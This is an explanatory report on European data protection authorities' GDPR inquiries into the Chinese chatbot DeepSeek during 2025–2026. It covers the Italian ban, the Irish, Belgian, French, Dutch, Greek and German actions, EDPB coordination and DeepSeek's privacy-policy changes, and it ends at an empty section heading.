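# European data protection inquiries into DeepSeek: Ireland, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, the EDPB and Berlin

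## Why could every European authority act against DeepSeek on its own?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. Its chatbot spread through Europe in January 2025, under a privacy policy that said the company kept users' data in China. Within weeks, data protection authorities across the EU were asking what DeepSeek did with that data. These independent public bodies enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, which has applied since 2018. Italy's authority blocked the service. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists steps in twelve other EU countries, from a consumer group's complaint in Portugal to an investigation by the authority in Greece. Under the GDPR, no single regulator could have led this effort.

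### The chatbot and its privacy policy

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers, known as a reasoning model (Silicon Republic). Christakis and Raj date the release to 27 January, the day US technology shares fell and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in market value. DeepSeek's chatbot soon became the most downloaded app in the United States (Fortune, 2025).

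When people use R1 through DeepSeek's app or website, whatever they type goes to the company's servers, where the model runs. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, and anyone may download them and run the model on their own computer. Prompts then stay on that computer, and DeepSeek receives nothing. Andrew Stiefel of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by Silicon Republic, saw no indication that self-hosted copies passed data to the Chinese government. The European inquiries concern the app and the website, although Luxembourg's authority also advised against installing the model's files, according to Christakis and Raj.

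DeepSeek's privacy policy at the time was dated 5 December 2024 and published only in English. The Lithuanian authority, the SDPI, told the public in February 2025 that the data it covered included the text users typed, the files they uploaded and their chat history. The policy also covered keystrokes, as Tom's Guide reported in *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them*. BGR quoted the policy as allowing DeepSeek to use people's interactions for "training and improving our technology". In a commentary on the service's security, Ahmed (2025) noted that DeepSeek would keep the information "for as long as necessary" and "in secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". Ahmed thought much of this fairly standard for a modern online service, but worried mostly about the storage location and the Chinese law that applied there.

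A privacy policy sets out what a company reserves the right to do, which can be more than it actually does. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek later told South Korea's regulator it had drafted the keystroke passage before deciding what data to collect, and had never collected keystroke data. In January 2025, though, European authorities had little evidence besides the policy.

### How EU law reaches a company in Hangzhou

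Article 3 of the GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council, 2016) sets out two main ways a company can come under the law, either of which is enough. The first is to have an establishment in the EU, such as a branch or subsidiary, and process personal data in the context of that establishment's activities. The second, in Article 3(2), applies to companies with no establishment in the EU that process the data of people who are there, in connection with offering them goods or services, paid or free, or monitoring their behaviour in the EU. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate, calls this the "targeting" criterion in its guidelines on Article 3.

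Under recital 23, in the GDPR's preamble, a company targets people in the EU if it evidently envisages offering them its service. Using a member state's language or currency, or mentioning customers there, may show this. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough on its own.

The data protection commissioner of the German state of Berlin concluded that the GDPR applied to DeepSeek under Article 3(2). The *Jahresbericht* (annual report) of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit for 2025 gives two facts in support: Apple's and Google's stores offered the app to users in Germany with a German-language description, and people could use the app itself in German. The store description is probably the better evidence, because its only purpose is to reach people who read German. A large language model will answer in German wherever its users live, because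 its training data contained the language. The app's use of German would be stronger evidence if the commissioner meant that its menus were in German too.

DeepSeek had taken the opposite view with Italy's authority, the Garante. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, what data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to reply, as Hunton noted. They answered on 29 January that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their activities. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj.

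The companies' argument had some basis in Article 3(2)(a), which depends on whom a company means to serve and would not cover a firm that really stayed out of Europe. The Garante answered in its order, the *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, that the website remained open to people in Italy and that users who had registered earlier could still log in. From this it concluded that the companies "unquestionably offer" the service there. Under recital 23, an accessible website is insufficient on its own, so the Italian reasoning is weaker on this point than Berlin's. But the companies' own reply supplied much of the missing support. They could withdraw the app from the Italian stores only because it had been on offer there, and the withdrawal did nothing about the accounts that people in Italy already had. Christakis and Raj call the companies' denial unpersuasive, and DeepSeek did not maintain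 it for long. By 14 February 2025, it had added a clause to its privacy policy for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

### Why no authority took the lead

Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each data protection authority is competent on the territory of its own member state. But if a company has offices in the EU and handles data across borders, Article 56 makes the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment the lead authority, and the company deals with that authority alone. This arrangement is known as the one-stop shop.

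Large American technology firms with their European headquarters in Ireland therefore answer mainly to the Irish Data Protection Commission. The French authority, for example, can handle a complaint about one of these firms itself only if the matter concerns an establishment in France or substantially affects people in France alone. Even then it must inform the Irish authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take over the case.

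The Berlin commissioner records that DeepSeek had no establishment anywhere in the EU. CADE's *Irish regulator wants answers from DeepSeek on data practices*, which covers the Irish authority's letter to the company, notes that DeepSeek, unlike the American firms, had not made Ireland its European base. Article 56 therefore did not apply, and under Article 55 each authority was competent on its own territory. The Irish authority had no more say over DeepSeek than the Croatian one, and neither needed anyone's permission to act.

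Years earlier, the EDPB had confirmed in draft guidance, summarised by JD Supra, that companies without an EU establishment cannot benefit from the one-stop shop, and that a representative in the EU does not by itself count as an establishment. So when DeepSeek appointed a firm in Vienna as its representative in late May 2025, the Austrian authority did not become the lead authority.

The one-stop shop spares a company from answering the same questions in country after country, but DeepSeek had no such protection. This also made work harder for the authorities, because each had to establish much the same facts for itself and could make orders only for its own territory. The Italian ban, for example, covers the data of people in Italy and did not protect users in France or the Netherlands. In Germany, responsibility is divided further because each federal state has its own data protection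 authority, which is why Berlin's commissioner was involved.

### A contact in the EU, and safeguards for data abroad

A company that comes under the GDPR through Article 3(2) has nearly all the duties of a European company. It needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, must explain those uses clearly, and must keep the data secure. Because it has no EU establishment, Article 27 also requires it to designate, in writing, a representative in the EU, which can be a person or a firm, whom authorities and users can contact. Public bodies are exempt, as are companies whose processing is occasional, involves no large-scale use of sensitive data and is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A chatbot that takes in prompts from the public all day is very unlikely to count as occasional processing.

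DeepSeek had no representative when the inquiries began, and the Garante listed this among the breaches in its order. An authority can order a representative to hand over information, and users can write to the representative in Europe to get a copy of their data or have it deleted. Luxembourg's authority warned on 3 February 2025 that without one people would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights, Christakis and Raj report. Failing to appoint a representative is also among the easiest breaches to prove, since an authority only has to show that the company has not appointed anyone. In May 2021, the Dutch authority fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 for the same breach, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

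Storing data in China raised a different problem. Chapter V of the GDPR regulates third-country transfers, which send personal data to recipients outside the European Economic Area. Data can go to a country without special arrangements if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which finds that the country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. China has no such decision, so a company that sends data there normally needs appropriate safeguards under Article 46. These are usually standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data to European standards. People must also have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies, which are hard to ensure in China because a contract between two companies does not bind the Chinese state. Otherwise, the GDPR allows transfers only under narrow exceptions, such as a person's explicit consent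 after a warning about the risks.

Berlin based its case on these rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover a user in Germany who types directly into a Chinese company's app. The Garante instead based its objection to storage in China on Article 32, the rule on security.

### From complaint to fine

The GDPR gives all the authorities the same basic powers, though national law sets the procedural details. The steps they can take vary greatly in severity.

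| Step | Main GDPR provisions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Articles 57(1)(f) and 77 | A person, or in some cases an association, asks the authority to act. The authority must look into the matter as far as is appropriate and tell the complainant how it is going. |
| Information request | Article 58(1)(a) | The authority orders the company or its representative to answer questions. |
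| Formal inquiry | Articles 57(1)(h) and 58(1) | The authority opens a case. It can carry out audits and obtain access to data, equipment and premises. |
| Corrective order or ban | Article 58(2) | The authority tells the company to change its practices, suspends data flows to a third country, or limits or bans the processing. |
| Fine | Articles 58(2)(i) and 83 | The authority imposes a fine, alone or on top of an order. |

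Authorities do not have to take the steps in this sequence. The Garante went from its first questions to a ban in two days, and an authority can open an inquiry without any complaint. News reports tend to call almost any contact between a regulator and a company an investigation, even if the regulator has only sent a letter. An authority can ask questions informally before it uses its power to demand answers, and it can warn the public, as several did over DeepSeek, without deciding anything about the company. The company may carry on as before until the authority issues an order.

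The GDPR sets two ceilings for fines. The lower is €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, and the upper is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher in each case. For both ceilings, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. The lower ceiling applies to failing to appoint a representative, failing to cooperate with the authority and poor security. The upper ceiling applies to processing data without a legal basis, breaching users' rights, including the right to clear information, and unlawfully transferring data to third countries. It also applies to ignoring an authority's order, so DeepSeek would face the upper ceiling if it continued to process Italian users' data after the ban.

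The maximum fine for storing data in China therefore depends on the legal argument used. The Garante classed the storage as a failure of security under Article 32, which carries a maximum of €10 million or 2% of turnover. Berlin treats it as an unlawful transfer, for which the maximum is twice as high.

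## What did the Irish, Belgian, French and Dutch authorities ask, and what came of it?

In the last three days of January 2025, the Irish data protection authority sent DeepSeek a letter, the Belgian authority received a complaint about the company, the French authority promised to ask questions, and the Dutch authority announced an investigation. A year later, Christakis and Raj reported no order or fine from any of the four. Most of the public information about these cases comes from brief statements to the press.

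### Ireland: a letter with no public sequel

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) wrote to DeepSeek on 29 January 2025, a day after Italy's Garante did. RTÉ's *Irish watchdog contacts DeepSeek amid data concerns* quotes Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, as saying the DPC was "requesting information on the data processing conducted in relation to data subjects in Ireland". The same sentence appears in Irish Legal News' *DeepSeek now in sights of EU data protection watchdogs* and in a Reuters report by Humphries. The statement mentions no deadline, legal power or suspected breach. The Garante had published its questions, but the reports on the Irish letter give only its general subject.

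Other outlets described the letter more dramatically than the DPC's own statement supports. Irish Examiner's *DeepSeek quizzed by Irish watchdog over China data fears* said the DPC had written "to flag its worries" about possible breaches of EU privacy law. The following week, The Journal's *How worried should we be about AI chatbots using our data?* called it a "warning letter". Under Article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR, a warning is a specific measure in which an authority tells a company that its planned processing is likely to break the law. A request for information involves no such judgement. The DPC presumably had concerns, but it did not set them out in public.

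The DPC's statement referred only to people in Ireland. The Irish Examiner called the DPC the main EU regulator for technology firms, but it did not have that role for DeepSeek. Irish Legal News quoted Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who thought that DeepSeek's lack of an EU establishment would make enforcement harder.

By the end of January 2026, Christakis and Raj had found no public information on any follow-up. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries announced during the year. They concern children's health records at a Dublin hospital, the social network X's use of personal data to train AI models, and TikTok's transfers of data to China. The report's chapter on supervision describes the DPC's work on AI products from LinkedIn, Meta, OpenAI and Etsy, but does not mention DeepSeek.

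DeepSeek may have answered to the DPC's satisfaction, ignored the letter, or continued the exchange in private. A freedom of information request is unlikely to show which, because Irish law exempts the DPC's regulatory files. The DPC received 68 such requests in 2025 and treated 53 as out of scope.

DeepSeek's app was already at the top of the download charts when the DPC sent its first question. The DPC can learn much more when a company comes to it before a launch, as OpenAI did in the same period. In February 2025, OpenAI told the DPC that it planned an EU launch of ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks such as making bookings. The DPC reviewed the company's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to users, and asked for a technical demonstration of the safeguards. It then recommended giving users clearer information. OpenAI changed its notices and launched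 the tool in July.

### Ireland's decision on TikTok

The DPC has gone much further with TikTok, another Chinese-owned service. It is TikTok's lead authority because the company has its main EU establishment in Ireland. On 30 April 2025, three months after the letter to DeepSeek, the DPC decided that TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China broke the GDPR. TikTok stored the data in other countries, but people in China could access it remotely. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers if it did not comply within six months. The other European authorities had agreed to the decision, which protected users throughout the European Economic Area.

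DeepSeek's privacy policy said openly that it kept the data in China, but the transfer rules may not cover this, because users send their data directly to a Chinese company. The legal position is different from TikTok's, whose European business gave people in China access to data it was responsible for.

TikTok appealed, which automatically suspended payment of the fine. It also asked the High Court to suspend the DPC's orders until it ruled on the appeal. TikTok argued that it would otherwise have to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars. The court agreed on 13 November 2025, on condition that TikTok gave its users more information about the transfers. According to the Berlin commissioner's press release, *TikTok muss Nutzer:innen über Datenübermittlungen nach China informieren* (BlnBDI, 2025), TikTok would notify users that their data was still going to China and that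 the DPC had found this unlawful.

The DPC appealed the suspension to the Supreme Court and lost. As Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated* explains, the judges held that Irish law, not EU law, sets the test for suspending such orders. They also said that courts should be slow to suspend measures that protect users. But they left the suspension in place because the High Court had by then heard the whole case and was better placed to judge its strength. TikTok could therefore continue the transfers while its appeal was pending, RTÉ reported.

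On appeal, the High Court upheld the finding against TikTok and the €530 million fine but told the DPC to reconsider the order suspending data transfers to China, according to Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026). The objection to that order was procedural, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). The Irish Times reported in *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) that the DPC had begun to reconsider the order by 30 June 2026. No order stopping the transfers was in force fourteen months after the DPC's decision.

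Collecting fines is also slow. A court must confirm a DPC fine before the company has to pay it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish* (2026) puts the DPC's total fines at about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million by September 2026. Any fine on DeepSeek would also need court confirmation, and the DPC would then have to collect it from a company with no Irish establishment.

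The DPC has continued to look into data going to China. In 2025 it opened another inquiry into TikTok, after the company discovered that some European data had been on servers there. In May 2026 it opened one into the online retailer SHEIN (Data Protection Commission, *DPC Opens Inquiry into Infinite Styles Services Co. Ltd. (SHEIN Ireland)*, 2026). Both companies have an Irish base.

### Belgium: did the authority open an investigation?

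The Belgian case began on 29 January 2025, when the consumer organisation Testachats filed a complaint asking the Belgian Data Protection Authority to temporarily restrict DeepSeek's processing of Belgian users' data. Its Italian sister organisation, Altroconsumo, had complained to the Garante the day before.

According to The Brussels Times' *Chinese AI DeepSeek hit with privacy complaint from Test Achats* (2025), Testachats' main concern was that data went to China without appropriate safeguards, because the Chinese state could obtain it there "without guarantees of transparency or proportionality". Testachats also alleged that DeepSeek had no adequate legal basis for using people's data, did not properly explain how it used the data to train its models, and lacked measures to protect minors.

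The Italian complaint made similar points. *The full story of DeepSeek* (2025), from Euroconsumers, the umbrella group to which both organisations belong, describes it in more detail. Altroconsumo objected that the privacy policy said too little about how long DeepSeek kept data and how people could exercise their rights. It also found no details of how the company checked users' ages.

Most of these objections rest on the text of the privacy policy, so the Belgian authority could assess them without seeing DeepSeek's systems. The complaint about minors is an exception, because a company may check ages without saying so in its policy. Christakis and Raj report some later evidence from South Korea, where the regulator found no age check at sign-up when the service launched, although DeepSeek's terms excluded children under 14.

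Sources disagree about what the Belgian authority did next. According to a Euroconsumers timeline and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek* (2025), it launched an investigation on 30 January. Christakis and Raj are inconsistent, writing in one passage that the authority confirmed receiving the complaint but declined to give details, and in another that it "reportedly opened a formal investigation" the next day.

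Further down the same page, Euroconsumers writes that Testachats soon learned that its complaint was admissible and that an investigation "would be opened". The accounts can be reconciled, because the authority could have told Testachats this while refusing to discuss the case with journalists. Testachats was in a position to know, so an investigation is likely. But Testachats also had an interest in presenting its complaint as a success, and the authority's only known public statement is that it had received the complaint.

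The outcome is just as unclear. Euroconsumers marks its file "Closed" on a later page about the case but gives no result for Belgium. The label may only mean that Euroconsumers has finished its own work. As a complainant, Testachats can go to court under Article 78 of the GDPR if the authority fails to deal with the complaint or gives no update on it for three months.

### France: questions promised

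On 30 January 2025, a spokesperson for the French authority, the CNIL, told Reuters that its AI department was "currently analysing this tool", in a statement that Christakis and Raj reproduce. The CNIL added that it would question DeepSeek to better understand how the system worked and what risks it posed to personal data.

The CNIL promised only to ask questions. It did not mention a complaint, allege a breach or announce a formal investigation. It named its AI department, but a separate panel, the restricted committee, decides on fines. Christakis and Raj's executive summary lists France among the countries where "investigations followed rapidly", which goes further than the CNIL's statement. Their entry on France ends with that statement, so it does not show whether the CNIL sent its questions or received answers.

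### The Netherlands: an investigation wider than DeepSeek

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, used stronger language. Reuters reported on 31 January 2025 that the authority would launch an investigation. On 3 February it published a warning to users in which its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, criticised the possible storage in China of the text and documents people entered into the chatbot. The authority pointed out that companies may store European users' data outside the EU only under strict conditions.

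Lewis Silkin says the Dutch investigation covers transfers of personal data to China more broadly. DeepSeek prompted it, but the authority also expected other Chinese chatbots to reach the Dutch market. This makes the result harder to trace, because the authority could end the investigation with general guidance or a case against a different company. Christakis and Raj report no outcome.

Wolfsen also warned people about uploading information on others. It could end up in China without those people's knowledge or consent, and the user might be responsible for an unlawful disclosure.

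That depends largely on who is using the chatbot and why. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it probably doesn't restrict someone who asks for help with a letter to a relative. But if an office worker pastes in a client's file, the employer is normally the controller of that file and needs a legal basis for giving it to another company. The rules on third-country transfers would also apply much more clearly than they do to a private user typing about their own life, because a European business would be sending the data to China.

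The Belgian and Dutch governments also restricted DeepSeek on government devices, as Christakis and Raj note. These restrictions were mainly security measures and did not establish whether the company had broken the GDPR.

### Why authorities warned users directly

Several other authorities also advised the public. Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, warned in *DeepSeek and data protection* (2025) that DeepSeek could record, transfer and analyse prompts "without a clear data protection framework". It advised people never to enter personal or confidential information. Poland's Personal Data Protection Office (2025) recommended "extreme caution", citing the Chinese government's extensive powers to obtain data. Lithuania's authority, the SDPI, asked people to think carefully before entering sensitive data or information about others. The authority in the German state of Hesse gave similar advice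 on AI services from outside the EU, without naming DeepSeek.

Christakis and Raj find these warnings unusual and attribute them to the difficulty of enforcement. Millions of people had downloaded the app within days, and the company had no representative in the EU and had just denied that European law applied to it. An authority needs evidence and a fair procedure before it can issue most orders, but it can publish advice the same day. Informing the public about risks is also one of an authority's tasks under the GDPR.

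A warning can be quite effective for people who have not yet used DeepSeek, because it can keep them from uploading documents, such as medical reports, that the company could then store. Employers can also act on the warning by telling staff which tools to avoid.

But a warning puts no obligation on DeepSeek, and it cannot retrieve data that users have already sent. It does little for people whose details someone else enters, or whose personal data the company collects from public websites to train its models. Many users will never see it. Christakis and Raj call the approach legitimate but imperfect, and object that it moves part of the burden of managing risk onto users.

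Warnings can also complicate the authorities' own legal case. The CNPD wrote that DeepSeek's model "has not been designed for European consumers". This was presumably meant to discourage people from using it, but it resembles DeepSeek's argument that the GDPR did not apply to the company, and the CNPD would have done better to leave it out.

### Responses in other countries

The remaining steps were mostly complaints, requests and public advice. All the dates in the table are from 2025.

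| Country | Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 30 or 31 January | The consumer organisation DECO Proteste complained to the data protection authority. | Euroconsumers; Christakis and Raj |
| Spain | 31 January or 3 February | The consumer organisation OCU complained to the data protection authority and asked it to intervene. | Euroconsumers; Christakis and Raj |
| Luxembourg | 3 February | The authority published advice to users. | CNPD; Christakis and Raj |
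| Croatia | 3 February (date of press report) | The authority had asked DeepSeek for information about its data processing. | Christakis and Raj |
| Poland | 7 February | The authority was analysing the service, advised extreme caution and exchanged information with other authorities. | Personal Data Protection Office |
| Lithuania | 11 February | The authority advised caution and was working with other authorities. | SDPI; Christakis and Raj |

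The date of OCU's complaint in Spain is uncertain. Euroconsumers lists it under 31 January in its timeline, but writes below that OCU "will follow soon". Euroconsumers said its members in Belgium, Spain and Portugal would cite the Italian ban and ask for similar action, but its case page gives no result for any of the three countries.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 31 January 2025 someone asked its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for copies of any requests it had sent DeepSeek about the lawful basis for using personal data to train AI, or about impact assessments. The ICO (2025) replied on 19 February that it held none, because it had not contacted the company about either subject by 31 January. The reply does not rule out contact about other matters, or later contact about these two.

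## How did the authorities coordinate, and what did DeepSeek change?

The European data protection authorities discussed DeepSeek at an EDPB plenary meeting on 11 February 2025, two weeks after the Garante sent the company its first questions. According to the minutes (EDPB, *102nd Plenary meeting*, 2025), the chair asked the members what they were doing about DeepSeek. Italy had issued its order, and other authorities were looking into the matter. One authority pointed out that noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had already filed several complaints about personal data going to companies in China.

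The members then expanded an existing task force on ChatGPT to cover AI enforcement in general, and agreed that it should be "the forum for coordination on DeepSeek". They also decided to set up a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters.

The EDPB (2025) announced these decisions in a press release on 12 February. The release mentions the task force and the team, but not DeepSeek or any other Chinese company. Reuters connected the decisions to DeepSeek in a report by Foo (2025), *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says*. The Lithuanian authority, the SDPI, had also told the public that DeepSeek was on the agenda. The EDPB confirmed the link only in the minutes, which the members approved a month later.

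### What the task force could do

The EDPB created the ChatGPT task force in April 2023, after the Garante took action against OpenAI. Reuters reported at the time that its purpose was "to foster cooperation and to exchange information" about possible enforcement. In January 2024 the members considered extending it to other generative AI tools, but the EU members voted 17 to 10 to limit it to ChatGPT, according to the EDPB's *89th Plenary meeting* (2024). When DeepSeek became popular a year later, the authorities therefore had no dedicated group for such a case and had to reverse their decision.

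A task force cannot give DeepSeek orders, fine it, or tell a national authority how to decide a case. The EDPB can issue binding decisions, but it mostly uses them to settle disputes between authorities in one-stop-shop cases, and DeepSeek fell outside the one-stop shop. According to the minutes of the February meeting, the quick response team would not limit the authorities' own powers. Italy could therefore keep its ban, and no other country had to copy it.

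The task force can still save the authorities work, because if one of them gets an answer from DeepSeek about where it stores data, the others can use that answer in their own cases. The task force can also help them avoid contradicting each other in public.

The members settled the details on 13 March. As the EDPB's *103rd Plenary meeting* (2025) records, they renamed the group the Generative AI Enforcement Task Force and told it to focus on companies without an establishment in the EU and to write a report on its work. The quick response team would run as a six-month pilot. Each authority would name at most two people to it, who would probably keep in touch through a messaging app.

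One of the members who prepared the proposal said the team would help authorities support each other and "present a united front". The team would not do substantive work on the cases that had prompted the idea, so DeepSeek stayed with the task force.

### Few public results

The EDPB published its 2025 annual report, *Clarity in action*, in April 2026. The section on task forces describes the AI task force as a platform for exchanging information about investigations and coordinating what authorities tell the public. The section gives no results and does not mention the quick response team. The EDPB's website lists a public report among the task force's duties.

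The pilot should have ended around September 2025. The team, the task force and DeepSeek do not appear in the EDPB's minutes for October 2025, November 2025, February 2026 or April 2026. This is only weak evidence that the groups were inactive, because the EDPB removes passages about investigations from its published minutes, and conversations in a messaging app leave no public record.

A shortage of staff may be part of the explanation. At the October meeting, the authorities compared their enforcement strategies. Several named AI as a priority, and many said they lacked resources and faced a growing number of complaints. By February 2026, some were also receiving complaints written with AI.

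The authorities have managed larger joint projects. Thirty-two of them examined in 2025 how organisations handle requests to delete personal data, and 764 organisations responded. The authorities published a common report in February 2026. But the topic of that project was chosen in advance and the authorities had a year to work on it, whereas DeepSeek's app spread in days.

The DeepSeek case offers little support for Christakis and Raj's lesson that coordinated rapid response mechanisms "prove valuable". The quick response team was created six weeks after the Italian ban, and by then the Irish, French and Dutch authorities had all announced their own steps. The team came too late to shape the first response to DeepSeek, though it may prove useful in a later case.

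### Germany and Greece pursue the missing representative

Two sets of authorities concentrated on a simpler problem, DeepSeek's failure to appoint the EU representative that the GDPR requires.

Eight German state authorities began a coordinated examination on 14 February 2025, according to heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek*. Each authority ran its own procedure, but they asked about the same thing. Christakis and Raj describe the examination once as a check on the representative and elsewhere as a review of DeepSeek's overall compliance with the GDPR. It may have started with the narrower question and expanded. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) had moved on to data transfers by 6 May, when it asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app in Germany or change its practices. The online tracker behind Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists no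 outcome for the joint examination.

The Greek case began on 30 January 2025, when the civil society group Homo Digitalis (2025) asked the Hellenic Data Protection Authority to use its investigative powers under Article 58 of the GDPR. A week later, the authority announced in *Hellenic DPA investigation of AI application and spyware* that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative into whether the DeepSeek app complied with the GDPR.

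On 21 May the Greek authority issued Interim Ruling 18/2025, which required DeepSeek to appoint a representative, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Greece*. DeepSeek told the authority on 28 May that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep GmbH, a firm in Vienna. The authority closed the case the next day.

It is unclear how much of the case the authority closed. Digital Policy Alert writes that it ended its investigation into the app, while Christakis and Raj write that it ended the investigation into the representative. The original announcement covered the app's legality as a whole, and appointing a representative in Vienna could not have resolved questions about training data or storage in China. If the authority closed the whole case, it left those questions undecided.

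### Why the Greek order worked within a week

DeepSeek could easily comply with the Greek order. Firms such as Prighter act as representatives for many companies, so DeepSeek only had to sign a contract with one and name it in its privacy policy. It did not have to move a server, change its model or stop collecting data. It also gave up no legal argument it was still using, because its privacy policy had contained a section for European users since February.

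The Greek order was also easy to check, because the authority only had to see a name and an address. An order to protect data in China to European standards would have led to a long dispute over what Chinese law allows and what DeepSeek's engineers had done. If DeepSeek had ignored the Greek order, the authority could have fined it without that dispute.

The ruling may have had less effect than the speed suggests. The Garante had listed the missing representative among its objections in January, the German authorities had been examining the issue since February, and DeepSeek had already appointed a local representative in South Korea. The company may have been looking for a European firm before the Greek authority ruled. But it went almost four months after the Italian ban without appointing a European representative, and it reported the appointment a week after an authority specifically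 ordered it.

A company needs only one representative for the whole EU, so the Greek order also meant that users in Portugal and authorities in Germany could write to the same office in Vienna.

### What DeepSeek changed in its privacy policy

DeepSeek began revising its policy before any European authority except the Garante had ordered it to act. The version of 14 February 2025 included a supplement for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Christakis and Raj also describe a version of 22 December 2025, which was current when they wrote.

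The December version is clearly better on legal bases. The Garante had complained that the original policy did not explain what made each use of data lawful. The policy now has a table that links each purpose to a legal basis, such as consent or the performance of DeepSeek's contract with the user. The policy also lists users' rights, including the rights to have data deleted and to complain to a data protection authority.

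The European section states that DeepSeek stores data in China, which is less of an advance because the original policy already said so. Disclosing the location lets people decide whether to use the service, but it does not make the storage lawful.

The December version names Prighter as the representative. DeepSeek probably added the name between late May and December, because the Greek authority was still ordering the company to appoint a representative in May. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have named one from the start, though Christakis and Raj can give that impression by discussing the December and February versions together.

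The policy is weakest on training. DeepSeek says it uses personal data to "train and improve" its technology and relies mainly on its legitimate interests. This legal basis lets a company use data without asking, unless people's interests and rights outweigh its own. Users can object by making a request under Article 21 of the GDPR, but the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. An opt-out setting is much simpler because users don't have to argue their case. Christakis and Raj found no clear opt-out from training for EU users in the policy, though the app could have a setting that the policy does not mention.

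DeepSeek also says it may collect "Public Personal Data" from online sources to train its models. It gives little detail about how it collects the data, which sites it uses or what it filters out. The Garante had asked about this in its first letter. People whose details appear on a website may never have used DeepSeek, in which case they have no account settings to change and little reason to read its policy.

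In July 2026 the EDPB adopted common guidelines for the authorities on web scraping (the automated collection of data from websites) for generative AI, according to a notice reposted by Europrivacy. The guidelines apply to private companies in general and contain no decision about DeepSeek.

### Did DeepSeek cooperate more in South Korea?

South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), got more from DeepSeek in three months than the European authorities did in a year. It wrote to the company on 31 January 2025, and at its request DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores on 15 February, although existing users could keep using it. The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company in the ByteDance group, without telling users or asking for their consent. DeepSeek added an age check, introduced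 an opt-out from training on 17 March and stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April. On 28 April it accepted the PIPC's recommendations, which included deleting the data it had already sent, and put the app back in the stores.

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, which made its threats credible. But the Garante also had a tough record, having blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and its ban on DeepSeek was harsher than anything the PIPC did. OpenAI had also shown that a company could get an Italian ban lifted within weeks by cooperating, which DeepSeek did not manage to do.

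They also point to market incentives and to structural differences in accountability. The incentives make more sense in terms of what DeepSeek could gain by cooperating than in terms of market size, which would favour Europe because the EU has more than eight times as many people as South Korea. A single regulator could reopen the whole South Korean market, while satisfying the Garante would have reopened only Italy. The app stayed available elsewhere in Europe while the other authorities asked their questions.

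The burden of the demands probably mattered as well. The PIPC wanted better information, an opt-out, deletion of some data and an end to one particular transfer, none of which required DeepSeek to stop running its service from China. The company made similarly limited changes in Europe when it rewrote its policy and appointed Prighter, but it did not comply with Berlin's request, which challenged the flow of data to China itself. DeepSeek's responses in Korea and Europe therefore differed less than they first appear to, although Korean users did get a clear opt-out and an inspection of where their prompts went.

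### Reports that DeepSeek sent user queries to Claude

New questions about users' prompts arose in September 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that seven Chinese AI companies had relayed customers' requests to Claude and collected its answers. A company can use such answers to train its own model, a technique known as distillation. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

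China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then opened an investigation into DeepSeek and another of the companies, Moonshot AI, over user data that may have reached Anthropic. Stan attributed this to a report by the news site The Information. Officials had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly by 22 September.

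If the requests included prompts from people in the EU, DeepSeek would also need a legal basis under the GDPR for passing those prompts to an American competitor, and Article 13 would require it to tell users who receives their data, or at least what kinds of recipients do. DeepSeek had not disclosed its transfers to Volcano Engine in its policy, so the PIPC discovered them by inspecting the company. A European authority that wants to know whether DeepSeek also passed users' prompts to Claude can now send its questions to Prighter in Vienna.

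## Why did Berlin report the app to Apple and Google, and was it right in law?

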